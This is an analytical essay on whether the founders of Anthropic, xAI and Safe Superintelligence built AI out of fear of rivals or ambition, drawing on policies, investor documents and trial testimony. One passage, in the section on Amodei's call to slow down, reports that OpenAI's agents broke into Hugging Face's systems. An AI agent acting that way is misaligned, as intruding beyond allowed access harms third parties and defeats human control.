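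Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model is the best evidence that the founders meant what they said about racing. They had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became famous. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This is the company's own account of its restraint, and a year-old startup may not have been ready to run a popular product anyway. Still, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which would have been hard for a founder who mainly wanted to win.

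### The argument as it stood in March 2023

*Core Views* is the fullest early statement of why Anthropic thinks it should exist. It starts from scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Several of the founders had worked these out at OpenAI in 2019, and their team then led the training of GPT-3. They concluded that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. They wrote that they might prefer progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

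This is the "coming anyway" step of race reasoning. The founders treated rapid progress almost as a fact of nature, although they had helped produce it. They were probably right that others would have scaled models up without them, since the method was simple and worked. But they had at least some influence over how soon it happened.

Anthropic then gave four reasons for doing safety research on the most advanced models. Some serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticize another's answers, work only with capable models. Researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require using them. The founders admitted that this approach created a "difficult trade-off", because research meant to make AI safe could also speed up dangerous AI. In response,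 they kept most of their work on improving capabilities unpublished and promised to make their safety commitments checkable by outsiders.

*Core Views* presents competition mainly as a hazard. The founders warned that rapid progress could set off races in which "corporations or nations" deploy AI systems that nobody should trust. They did not say that Anthropic had to win such a race to keep AGI from OpenAI or China. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) explained the founding to US senators that December by repeating the opening of *Core Views* almost word for word. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder and knew the history at first hand, but the company had a standard account by then, so his statement adds little independent evidence.

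The table gives a date for each part of the argument, but the founders could have made any of these points earlier, since there are few public statements from the first year.

| Part of the argument | Date and source | How the founders put it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs large models | May 2021, funding announcement | Implied by the plan to build "large-scale AI systems" |
| The same point, made directly | March 2022, podcast interview | "You basically need to have these large models" |
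| A careful laboratory can influence others | March 2022, podcast interview | Anthropic should set a good example |
| Powerful AI is probably coming soon, whatever we might prefer | March 2023, *Core Views* | We must prepare for what we anticipate |
| The leading companies may soon be impossible to catch | April 2023, press reports of a fundraising document | "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" |

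### What Anthropic told investors

The last row comes from fundraising documents that Anthropic had not meant to publish, which TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. As AIwire (2023) relayed, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It expected the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". According to VentureBeat, the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries.

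Anthropic was asking investors for money to build a very large model and telling them that a lead in AI might become permanent. This is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's remark a year earlier that Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead. TechCrunch reported that the planned model would need about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and described this as several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest models of the day. That comparison could not properly account for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three weeks before without disclosing its size.

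The two statements can be reconciled if "anyone" meant newcomers. Anthropic could have planned to stay level with OpenAI while both moved ahead of everyone else, though that would be an odd reading for investors to take from a pitch for billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI. Another defense is that a safety-minded laboratory has to be among the leaders before it becomes too late to catch up. If the forecast was right, that would be a strong argument for Anthropic's strategy. But the argument does not appear in any of the reported passages, and an ordinary startup with no interest in safety could have made the same forecast.

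Audience probably explains much of the difference. The Amodeis spoke about restraint on a podcast about existential risk and about permanent leads in a pitch to investors. When Anthropic publicly announced the funding round for which it had written the pitch, it again emphasized safety, and the investor joining its board praised its mission "to build reliable and honest AI systems". Anthropic's leaders may have believed what they told both audiences. But the pitch shows that by early 2023 the company was appealing to competition to raise money, while its public statements still treated competition chiefly as a danger.

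Anthropic's interest in commerce predates 2023. VentureBeat recalled that Dario Amodei had already seen many opportunities for commercial value in 2021, and the launch announcement mentioned deploying systems. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million and described the purpose as "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for safety research. The founders wanted to be near the front from the beginning, and this always required a lot of money. But the idea that Anthropic had to beat competitors seems to have grown with the company.

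### Did Anthropic make the race worse?

An obvious objection is that Anthropic's founders were worried about a race and entered it anyway. They took experienced staff from OpenAI, showed investors that a new laboratory could raise money on its founders' reputations, and gave OpenAI another competitor. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticizes *Core Views* for ignoring incentives. He writes that the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that the company needed to explain why it would resist them. He also says *Core Views* doesn't explain how the company's work would affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety research.

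Anthropic's reply can be put in the same terms as the earlier sum about OpenAI. There, g and n were the chances of disaster if the leader or the newcomer wins, q the newcomer's chance of winning, and h the risk that competition adds, and the newcomer helped only if q(g − n) was greater than h. Anthropic claims a further benefit, which is that its research and example make the other laboratories safer. Call that reduction in risk e. It applies when somebody else wins, so:

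risk = (1 − q)(g + h − e) + q(n + h) = g + h − q(g − n) − (1 − q)e

The newcomer now helps if q(g − n) + (1 − q)e is greater than h. With the earlier invented figures (g = 30%, n = 20%, q = 20%), the newcomer's chance of winning lowers the risk by two percentage points. If Anthropic's influence makes its rivals three points safer, the risk falls by another 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points, for a total of 4.4. If competition added three points of risk, Altman's 2015 plan would be harmful and Anthropic's would be beneficial.

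This is a better argument than OpenAI's founders had, because a laboratory can do good without winning. But it depends heavily on e, which Matuschak says *Core Views* never argued for. In 2022 the Amodeis gave some reasons to expect a benefit. They published their safety research and released lectures and software for others to use. They did not estimate how much safer this would make OpenAI or Google, or how much faster those companies would move because Anthropic existed. Nobody has measured either effect well since, so the objection remains unresolved.

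The founders also pointed to the company's legal form as a check on its incentives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Daniela Amodei explained in 2022 that shareholders could not successfully sue it for putting its mission ahead of their profits, for example by holding back a language model that seemed unsafe. That protection helps managers who choose caution but does very little to make them choose it, and Matuschak worried that they wouldn't want to. Dario thought the form mattered most as a way of telling investors and employees what to expect.

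### A pause that depends on the competition

In March 2023, *Core Views* said that Anthropic would soon promise to "only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold if safety standards can be met". It made no exception for what rivals might do. The company turned this promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more powerful models to stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei presented the policy to governments and other companies at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023 (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

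Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is race reasoning written into a company rule. It can be true that if a less careful rival is level with Anthropic, stopping alone gives the rival the lead and may not make anyone safer. It may also be that nobody expected the company to keep an unconditional promise to stop once billions of dollars were at stake, and stating the condition honestly is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep. The condition resembles the earlier test of whether a founder slows down when his rival falls behind.

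If every company adopts the same rule, two laboratories that are level will not pause even if both would prefer to stop, because neither has a lead. A laboratory that is three months ahead can pause for about three months at most before the other catches up and the condition lapses. The rule therefore permits shorter pauses as the race gets closer, and none when the laboratories are level, which is perhaps when a mistake is most likely. A company also has to judge its lead without knowing what its rivals have trained in secret, and it has a financial interest in concluding that the lead is small.

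The change is better evidence about Anthropic in 2026 than about its founding. In 2022 Dario Amodei had hoped that a careful laboratory would pull others toward its standards. Four years later, other laboratories' behavior had helped lead Anthropic to loosen one of its own. The dates are consistent with a defender's view that the founders had learned how little one company can do alone, which Amodei had also admitted in 2022. They are also consistent with a critic's view that Anthropic kept its original promise only until doing so required sacrifice.

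### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the whole AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he was alarmed that AI systems were beginning to help improve themselves and that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators get the same access to AI companies as employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that the effort then extend to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

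In the essay he also explains why Anthropic builds AI. He wrote that not building it deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He says he and his co-founders therefore looked for a middle way, in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and makes rivals compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". He also says they had grappled with the benefits and risks since the beginning, and the 2022 interview supports this. The concern about authoritarian powers is harder to find in the early statements. In that interview he mentioned China in a list of places that had trained large models, alongside South Korea and Israel. He did not give China as a reason for founding the company then, though it may have worried him from the start.

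Several people suspected Amodei's motives, and The Indian Express names the investor David Sacks among them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but mainly objects to letting the industry police itself. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents.

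A company in the lead has selfish reasons to favor a coordinated slowdown. It would keep its position, spend less on computing, and look responsible to regulators. But a chief executive about to sell shares usually promises investors faster growth, and asking to improve the product more slowly undercuts that promise. The timing is therefore weak evidence of motive either way.

His earlier statements count somewhat in his favor. *Core Views* expressed a preference for slower progress in March 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI and was not preparing a share offering. It also said that the company might one day have to "sound the alarm", but that the systems then available posed no imminent danger. That assessment matches his 2026 explanation of why the pause that Musk and others demanded in 2023 was premature. He did not invent these views to protect a lead, but they don't show whether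 he would act on them unilaterally. The February policy suggests that he would not without a clear lead.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. The promise went further than agreement, because evaluators with that access could embarrass the company and would be hard to remove quietly. A rival had copied a safety commitment within hours, which is the clearest example of what Anthropic's founders had hoped for in 2022. But OpenAI had its own reasons to want credibility after the Hugging Face attack, and it had already paused some training for about two weeks over the summer. Anthropic's example may have sped up a step that OpenAI was ready to take.

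Altman was less specific about slowing down. He did not say how much slower OpenAI would go, or what Anthropic and Google would have to do first. Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Altman wrote the next day that the companies need not wait for an exemption or for legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He was talking about safety standards and monitoring, which companies can adopt without limiting their output.

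Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." It required no sacrifice from him and no commitment from his company, and Outlook India notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its computing and AI development. His agreement is a little more informative because he had often criticized Anthropic, but he had also warned about AI for more than a decade while continuing to build it. Hassabis also agreed that the pace should be slower. OpenAI's founders had once justified their laboratory by the danger that Hassabis might win, and now he and Altman publicly agreed about the pace. If the old fear of Hassabis was still part of OpenAI's reason for racing, his support should have made it easier for OpenAI to slow down.

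Support for coordination is weak evidence of sincerity because supporters would have to stop only if their rivals stopped too. People who are frightened of AI will want such an agreement, but so will people who are merely tired of paying for the race. The specific terms they would accept are more revealing. A frightened leader should accept limits that end his lead, inspectors he did not choose, and rules that still bind him when a rival outside the agreement makes progress. None of the three men had offered all of that by mid-September.

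The September essay also casts doubt on the oldest step in the argument. In an essay that January, Amodei had called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He can believe that AI is inevitable and that people can still choose how fast it comes. But if a few companies could slow it down in 2026, its speed had depended partly on the choices of people like him. There were fewer serious competitors in 2021, so an agreement might have been easier to reach. He could fairly answer that nobody would have signed one before the models had done anything alarming, and that Anthropic had to become a leading company before Altman would listen to it.

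## xAI and Safe Superintelligence, founded by two people who left OpenAI

Musk and Sutskever both helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and each later founded another laboratory to compete with OpenAI. By then they knew how quickly a laboratory founded to counter a rival can become a competitor itself. If fear of a rival had been the main reason they started OpenAI, we might expect that fear to come up again when they founded their new laboratories.

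### Musk in the spring of 2023

Musk was unhappy with OpenAI before he founded xAI. Messages that OpenAI later published show Altman deciding on 23 October 2022 how to answer a complaint from Musk. The person advising Altman wrote that it was "unclear what the actual issue is here" and suggested that Musk might be upset about having no stock, about the public still seeing OpenAI as the entity he had funded, or about its direction. In his draft reply, Altman agreed that the situation felt bad and renewed an old offer of equity. He was still trying to placate Musk in February 2023, when he wrote "You're my hero" in a text quoted by Fortune (2026).

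Musk was already recruiting for a new laboratory that month. The chronology below relies on 2023 press reports and a Nevada company filing rather than court exhibits.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Reporters learn that Musk has spent several weeks approaching researchers, including Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind |
| 9 March | Musk registers xAI in Nevada, with himself as the only director |
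| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 11–14 April | Reporters learn that Musk has bought about 10,000 GPUs, which early reports link to Twitter |
| 17 April | Musk tells Fox News that he is going to start an AI company |
| 12 July | xAI launches publicly |
| Early November | xAI releases its first model, Grok |

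The order of the registration and the letter matters, and accounts of the trial disagree about it. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of live coverage, Musk signed the letter "shortly before he incorporated" xAI. The March dates suggest he incorporated xAI first. But Musk may not have signed the letter on the day it was dated, and he could have agreed to sign while the organizers were still drafting it.

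Musk's public reasons changed over these months. The letter warned of an out-of-control race between laboratories. In April he spoke of starting a company as a third option beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft, although he had registered it more than five weeks earlier. In July, two days after the launch, he gave race reasoning in its usual form, saying that he would have preferred a pause but had concluded that one wasn't realistic.

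In 2018 Musk had told OpenAI's founders that they needed billions of dollars a year to matter beside Google. He could raise that much himself in 2023, so founding xAI was consistent with this view. His earlier concern about Google's dominance explains the decision less well, because OpenAI, with Microsoft's money, had already become the counterweight he said he wanted. Musk could answer that OpenAI had become closed and dependent on one large company, and that two dominant companies are not much safer than one. That argument is reasonable, but it would also justify founding another laboratory whenever an existing one succeeds.

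### Did he want a pause?

Musk had been recruiting for xAI since at least February and registered the company thirteen days before the date on the letter. The chip purchase became public twenty days after that date, and an order of that size was probably under way earlier. These dates don't fit the simple version of a defense his supporters could offer, that he wanted everyone to stop and built xAI only because nobody did. If he had waited to see whether the letter worked, he would have started hiring and buying chips in April at the earliest, after the large laboratories had ignored it.

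A stronger version of this argument is that Musk may have thought it best if everybody paused, and worst if the others kept building without him. Somebody with those preferences could honestly sign the letter and prepare a laboratory in the same month. But he could have made the letter more persuasive by announcing that he had a laboratory ready and would hold it back if OpenAI and Google stopped, and he didn't. According to techyes, when OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial why he had not disclosed xAI, Musk answered that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. He had reason to play down the letter because he was accused of hypocrisy, but his answer makes his signature weaker evidence that he expected to be bound by it.

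Musk's critics say that he was building while asking his rivals to stop. The letter's terms suited a newcomer like xAI, which had no system near GPT-4's level to pause. If xAI needed 18 months to match GPT-4, the leaders would be 18 months ahead by then without a pause, but only 12 months ahead with a six-month pause. Musk didn't break the letter's terms, since by xAI's own account the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4.

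To distinguish between these explanations, we would need the day Musk signed the letter, the day he committed to buying the chips, and the day xAI began its first large training run. If he ordered the chips before signing and then trained as soon as they arrived, he didn't delay the project in the hope of a pause. If he told his staff that spring to wait for the other laboratories to respond, that would be good evidence for his defenders' explanation. Even with these dates, we couldn't know whether he would have stopped if OpenAI had agreed to. For now, the critics' explanation is more likely, since Musk isn't known to have delayed any step at xAI because of the letter.

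### What he told the jury about xAI

At the trial Musk said OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit, according to Axios. By that standard xAI, a for-profit company, couldn't be safe either. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same cross-examination he agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit and socially beneficial. OpenAI's lawyer then pointed out that Musk had started no nonprofits since OpenAI, though he had the money. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI, but they stole the charity," he answered, according to Robertson, who covered the trial live. He may have meant that people shouldn't trust a charity that turns itself into a business. That would be a better argument, but it concerns broken promises rather than whether profit makes AI dangerous.

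Musk also played down the competition between xAI and OpenAI. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand* reports that he called xAI only "technically" a competitor, with a very small market share. This helped him in court, because OpenAI was arguing that he had sued to help xAI. But by the standard he had applied to OpenAI in 2018, a laboratory that far behind could hardly be a safeguard against the leader.

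### A text to Zuckerberg

On 3 February 2025 Zuckerberg texted Musk to praise DOGE, the cost-cutting project Musk was running for the Trump administration. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's teams were on alert to take down posts threatening Musk's staff or revealing their private details, and asked whether he could do anything else. Musk reacted with a heart and asked whether Zuckerberg would consider joining him and others in "bidding on the OpenAI IP". Zuckerberg preferred to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested calling the next day. Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, quotes the exchange from an exhibit the court unsealed in March 2026.

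Later that month Musk's group made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for OpenAI. According to the court filings, neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid or signed a letter of intent. CTV News reported that Musk had disclosed in sworn answers to OpenAI's questions that he had approached Zuckerberg, and that OpenAI then asked a judge to make Meta hand over its documents about the bid. Meta objected that the request was too burdensome.

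In 2015 Musk had counted Facebook among the rivals OpenAI had to match. Ten years later he invited Facebook's founder to help him buy OpenAI's technology. By then, according to a statement in the filings, Meta was spending heavily on its own AI and offering some leading researchers $100 million or more. If Musk mainly feared that AGI would end up with a careless or too powerful company, he needed a reason to trust Meta more than OpenAI. He gave none in the text, and he didn't ask what Meta would do with the technology. His use of "IP" (intellectual property) also suggests he was thinking about who would own the technology, not about restoring a charity.

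This is a lot to infer from one sentence. Musk needed very rich partners for a bid of that size, and he may have raised conditions on the phone. He also presented the bid as a way to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. His lawyers called the messages "tangential and prejudicial" and said OpenAI wanted them in evidence only to turn people against him. The messages still help in judging his motives, because he wrote to Zuckerberg privately and had no need to impress him with talk of safety. He treated one AI competitor as a possible ally against another, as any businessman might.

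### Sutskever's founding statement

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the following month with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* describes superintelligence as AI that is smarter than people.

Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, is short and names no rival. It doesn't argue that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, or that others would build it badly. It calls safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and invites engineers to work on it. This reasoning is closer to Hassabis's reasons for starting DeepMind than to Altman's email about Google. Its one faint comparison with other laboratories is a promise of "no distraction by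 management overhead or product cycles", which readers in 2024 could easily take as a reference to OpenAI. Its description of the company as "an American company" might hint at competition with China, but the same sentence is about offices and recruiting. As with OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, the lack of a named rival is weak evidence that the founders had none in mind.

SSI promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". If safety comes first, "as fast as possible" may sometimes mean not advancing capabilities at all. The founders didn't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or whether they would still wait if another company was about to finish first. OpenAI's Charter had at least addressed that situation. SSI's founders wrote that their approach would let them "scale in peace", which assumes that a small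 laboratory can ignore the race around it.

They also claimed that their business model kept their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but didn't describe the model. They mentioned no limit on investors' returns, no controlling nonprofit and no outside board. The protection seems to have been that SSI had nothing to sell. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the first product would be safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then", a remark repeated by Global Village Space. Having no product removes the pressure to please customers. It does less to relieve pressure from investors, who can wait a few years but will eventually want their money back. The founders' claim covered only "short-term" pressures, so it didn't rule this out.

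### What Sutskever said under oath

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. Asked why he had left OpenAI, he said, "Ultimately, I had a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said he had founded SSI to do "a new and different kind of research" and wouldn't elaborate. He cited neither Altman nor the danger of another company's AGI as the reason. He had good reason to be brief, since he was discussing a secretive company in front of a competitor's lawyers, but he could easily have offered race reasoning without revealing any secrets.

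Sutskever distrusted Altman before he founded SSI. In the autumn of 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at the trial in May 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. But the memo was about honesty and management, which he thought affected safety among other things. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a simpler account, in which Sutskever wanted to restrain dangerous models and Altman wanted profit.

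Sutskever's evidence against Altman was also partly secondhand. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of her claims with the people involved. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also voted to bring Altman back within days of the firing. That is hard to explain if he thought Altman was too dangerous to run the company, unless he judged that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart, as its executives had told the board. His distrust of Altman helps explain why he left OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why he started a laboratory instead of joining an existing one.

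The best test of Sutskever's attitude to rivals came that same weekend in November 2023, when OpenAI's board discussed merging with Anthropic. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Anthropic wasn't obviously that close, so the promise didn't strictly apply, but a merger could have removed one competitor from the race and put people known for caution in charge. Other directors were more supportive, but Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and explained only, "I just didn't want to." At the trial he said more mildly that he was "not excited", according to CTech. He may have had good reasons, such as the risk of merging two companies in a crisis. Still, his opposition looks more like loyalty to his own laboratory than a wish to end the race.

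Sutskever had reacted similarly to Inflection, a competing laboratory founded by Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor. In October 2022, less than two years before founding his own competitor, Safe Superintelligence, he told Altman that he felt "betrayed by him [Hoffman] founding a direct competitor", according to an exhibit quoted by techyes.

One passage of the deposition comes closer to race reasoning. Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at acquiring power, and that choosing among such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for "a saint" to end up in charge, but "worth trying". He could have been describing SSI, though he didn't say so. He was giving his view as of 2025, and in 2017 he had already worried that either Hassabis or Musk could become a dictator. The most direct motive he has given for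 founding SSI is a research idea he wanted to pursue, and nothing disclosed so far shows that fear of a rival mattered more.

### From "one product" to a first model

SSI kept quiet for two years. Gross, by then its chief executive, left in 2025 for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, an awkward departure for a company that had described its whole team as focused on one goal. In an interview that November with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the years of progress through scale alone were ending and that AI was returning to an "age of research", according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese-language report. If he was right, a small laboratory with a new idea could catch up without matching its rivals' spending. He also told Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. That is a sensible safety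 argument, but it weakens the case for SSI's original plan to release nothing before superintelligence.

By July 2026 Sutskever also wanted to scale up. Nvidia announced an investment in SSI and access to its newest chips, which would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI had published no notable models or papers by then, but investors valued it at $32 billion.

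Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) notes that SSI had previously used Google's chips and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of its investors. Alphabet also owns DeepMind, the laboratory that had worried Sutskever in 2017. He probably would not have taken Alphabet's money and relied on its computers if keeping AGI away from Google were still a main concern. He may have changed his mind about Hassabis, or decided that he could use Google's help without giving it any control.

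In August 2026, SSI investor Gavin Baker said the company planned to release its first model that month. Globes reported, without naming a source, that some backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. If so, SSI was less insulated from commercial pressure than its founders had claimed. Releasing an ordinary language model would also contradict what Sutskever told Bloomberg in 2024, unless he considered it safe superintelligence. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, written some time after Nvidia's investment, still described SSI by its original aim of "one goal and one product" and mentioned no release.

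## Four readings of the record

Two weeks into the Musk v. OpenAI trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had found no decisive evidence of who was telling the truth about the company's early years. It quoted the judge as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The jurors were considering promises about a charity, but people who read the same documents for the founders' motives disagree just as much. Some accept that the founders built AI because they feared a rival. Others think the founders wanted achievement, money or control and used the rival as an excuse. Others think they had both motives from the start. A few researchers care less about motive and argue that talk of a race helped to start one.

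### Fear of a rival made them build

This reading is the founders' own account, and Musk gave the fullest version under oath. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, he testified that he became convinced a separate, safety-focused nonprofit was necessary because Larry Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously. "I could have started it as a for-profit, and I chose not to," he said. Altman defends a milder version, in which he wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's control.

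The evidence is strongest for Musk, who was privately alarmed about DeepMind well before he funded OpenAI. The choice of a nonprofit also fits this reading, since a founder who mainly wanted to get rich would be unlikely to start a charity. But a few weeks before the launch, Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit, so he was less attached to the nonprofit form than he told the jury. He also testified that he "came up with the idea", though in the published emails Altman proposed the laboratory to him.

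Musk's later conduct is harder to explain. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), the judge pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was building a competitor to OpenAI despite the dangers he described. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he warned the staff of Cursor, a coding-software company SpaceX had bought, that AI was uncontrollable, while urging SpaceX to catch up with its rivals. Race reasoning assumes that it matters who builds AGI first. But if nobody can control AGI, a careful builder has little advantage over a careless one, and hurrying only brings the danger closer.

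Musk had given a possible reply at the trial. He compared AI to a very smart child whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and to care about humanity. On this view, it matters who builds AGI because the builder instills its values. That removes the contradiction, but Musk would still have to show that he can instill good values more reliably than Google or OpenAI. His own chatbot gives reason to doubt this. Axios noted that Grok tended to post racist messages and generate explicit images of children.

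### Ambition came first

Each side's lawyers said something like this about the other. Musk's team argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's mission and enriched themselves, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as anyone at OpenAI. In Axios's summary, Savitt implied that Musk's worries about safety sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel". He also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed Musk's meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

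These accusations differ in what they imply about the founders' original motives. Musk's lawyers described a betrayal, which requires an original promise. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) likewise describes founding principles at OpenAI and Anthropic giving way to an "arms race for market share". Founders who later lose their ideals may well have been sincere at the start. Only Savitt's argument implies that the stated fear was doubtful from the beginning, and he applied it only to Musk.

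The most damaging story about Altman dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned American intelligence officials of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2015, Altman had used almost the same phrase, "Manhattan Project for AI", to describe the lab he wanted to start.

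If the report is right, Altman was willing to use fear of a rival to raise money, and at least one listener thought he exaggerated the threat. The report doesn't show why he founded OpenAI, which was already more than a year old by then. He might also have believed what he said, since China announced its national AI plan in 2017. But a government plan to promote an industry is very different from a Manhattan Project.

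Ambition alone doesn't explain as well why Musk kept bringing up Hassabis in private, or why the founders began with a nonprofit. A critic could reply that they gave up little by choosing a nonprofit in 2015. It helped them recruit idealistic scientists, and someone who wants achievement or control doesn't need shares to get either. That reply is fair for Altman and Brockman but works less well for Musk, who was putting in most of the money.

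Musk's public statements about AI are unreliable. In March 2026 he posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". Less than eight weeks later, he was asked under oath whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI and answered "No", according to Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling*. He may have been boasting to investors in March or minimizing a conflict of interest in April, so his testimony about his 2015 motives also deserves caution.

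### Both motives, and an argument accepted too easily

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI arms race* observed that nearly all of OpenAI's founders had warned strenuously about AI while trying to build it as fast as possible and planning for-profit companies they would control. One explanation is that they were hypocrites. Another is that they were both frightened and ambitious, and didn't closely examine an argument for doing what they already wanted to do. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion, and it resembles the neutralization that Sykes and Matza described.

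Some readers who debated the published emails online defend this explanation. One guessed that if Page had been more careful, Musk would have found some other fault in whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important thing in the world and think they can do it better than anyone else. The reader predicted from this that the founders would show surprisingly little interest in joining somebody else's project and improving it.

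The record fits the prediction fairly well. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, and nobody in the published 2015 emails suggested working for safety inside Google. Sutskever opposed merging OpenAI with Anthropic in 2023. But the Amodeis spent years trying to do safety research inside OpenAI before they left, and DeepMind's founders reportedly negotiated an ethics board when they joined Google. The explanation therefore seems to fit Musk and Altman better than founders in general.

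This reading's main weakness is that it can accommodate almost any evidence. A worried email would be evidence of the fear, a request for equity would be evidence of the ambition, and the absence of either could mean that the founders left it unsaid. We can test the reading by comparing how carefully the founders examined arguments for and against building AI. Altman dismissed the possibility of stopping AI in a sentence. When Hassabis sent an essay arguing that open research was dangerous, the founders settled on an answer within about an hour. In 2017, they spent weeks on how to divide the equity. Sutskever and Brockman examined race reasoning closely that September, when Musk's version of it would have put him in charge of them.

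This pattern suggests that the founders were most critical of the argument when it threatened their own position. But they also talked a great deal outside email. Another reader in the same debate objected that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, had each met Bostrom, and had held long, reflective discussions. If so, the emails make their thinking look hastier than it was. The founders could still have discussed the dangers at length without examining their own plan critically enough.

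### Talk of a race helped to create one

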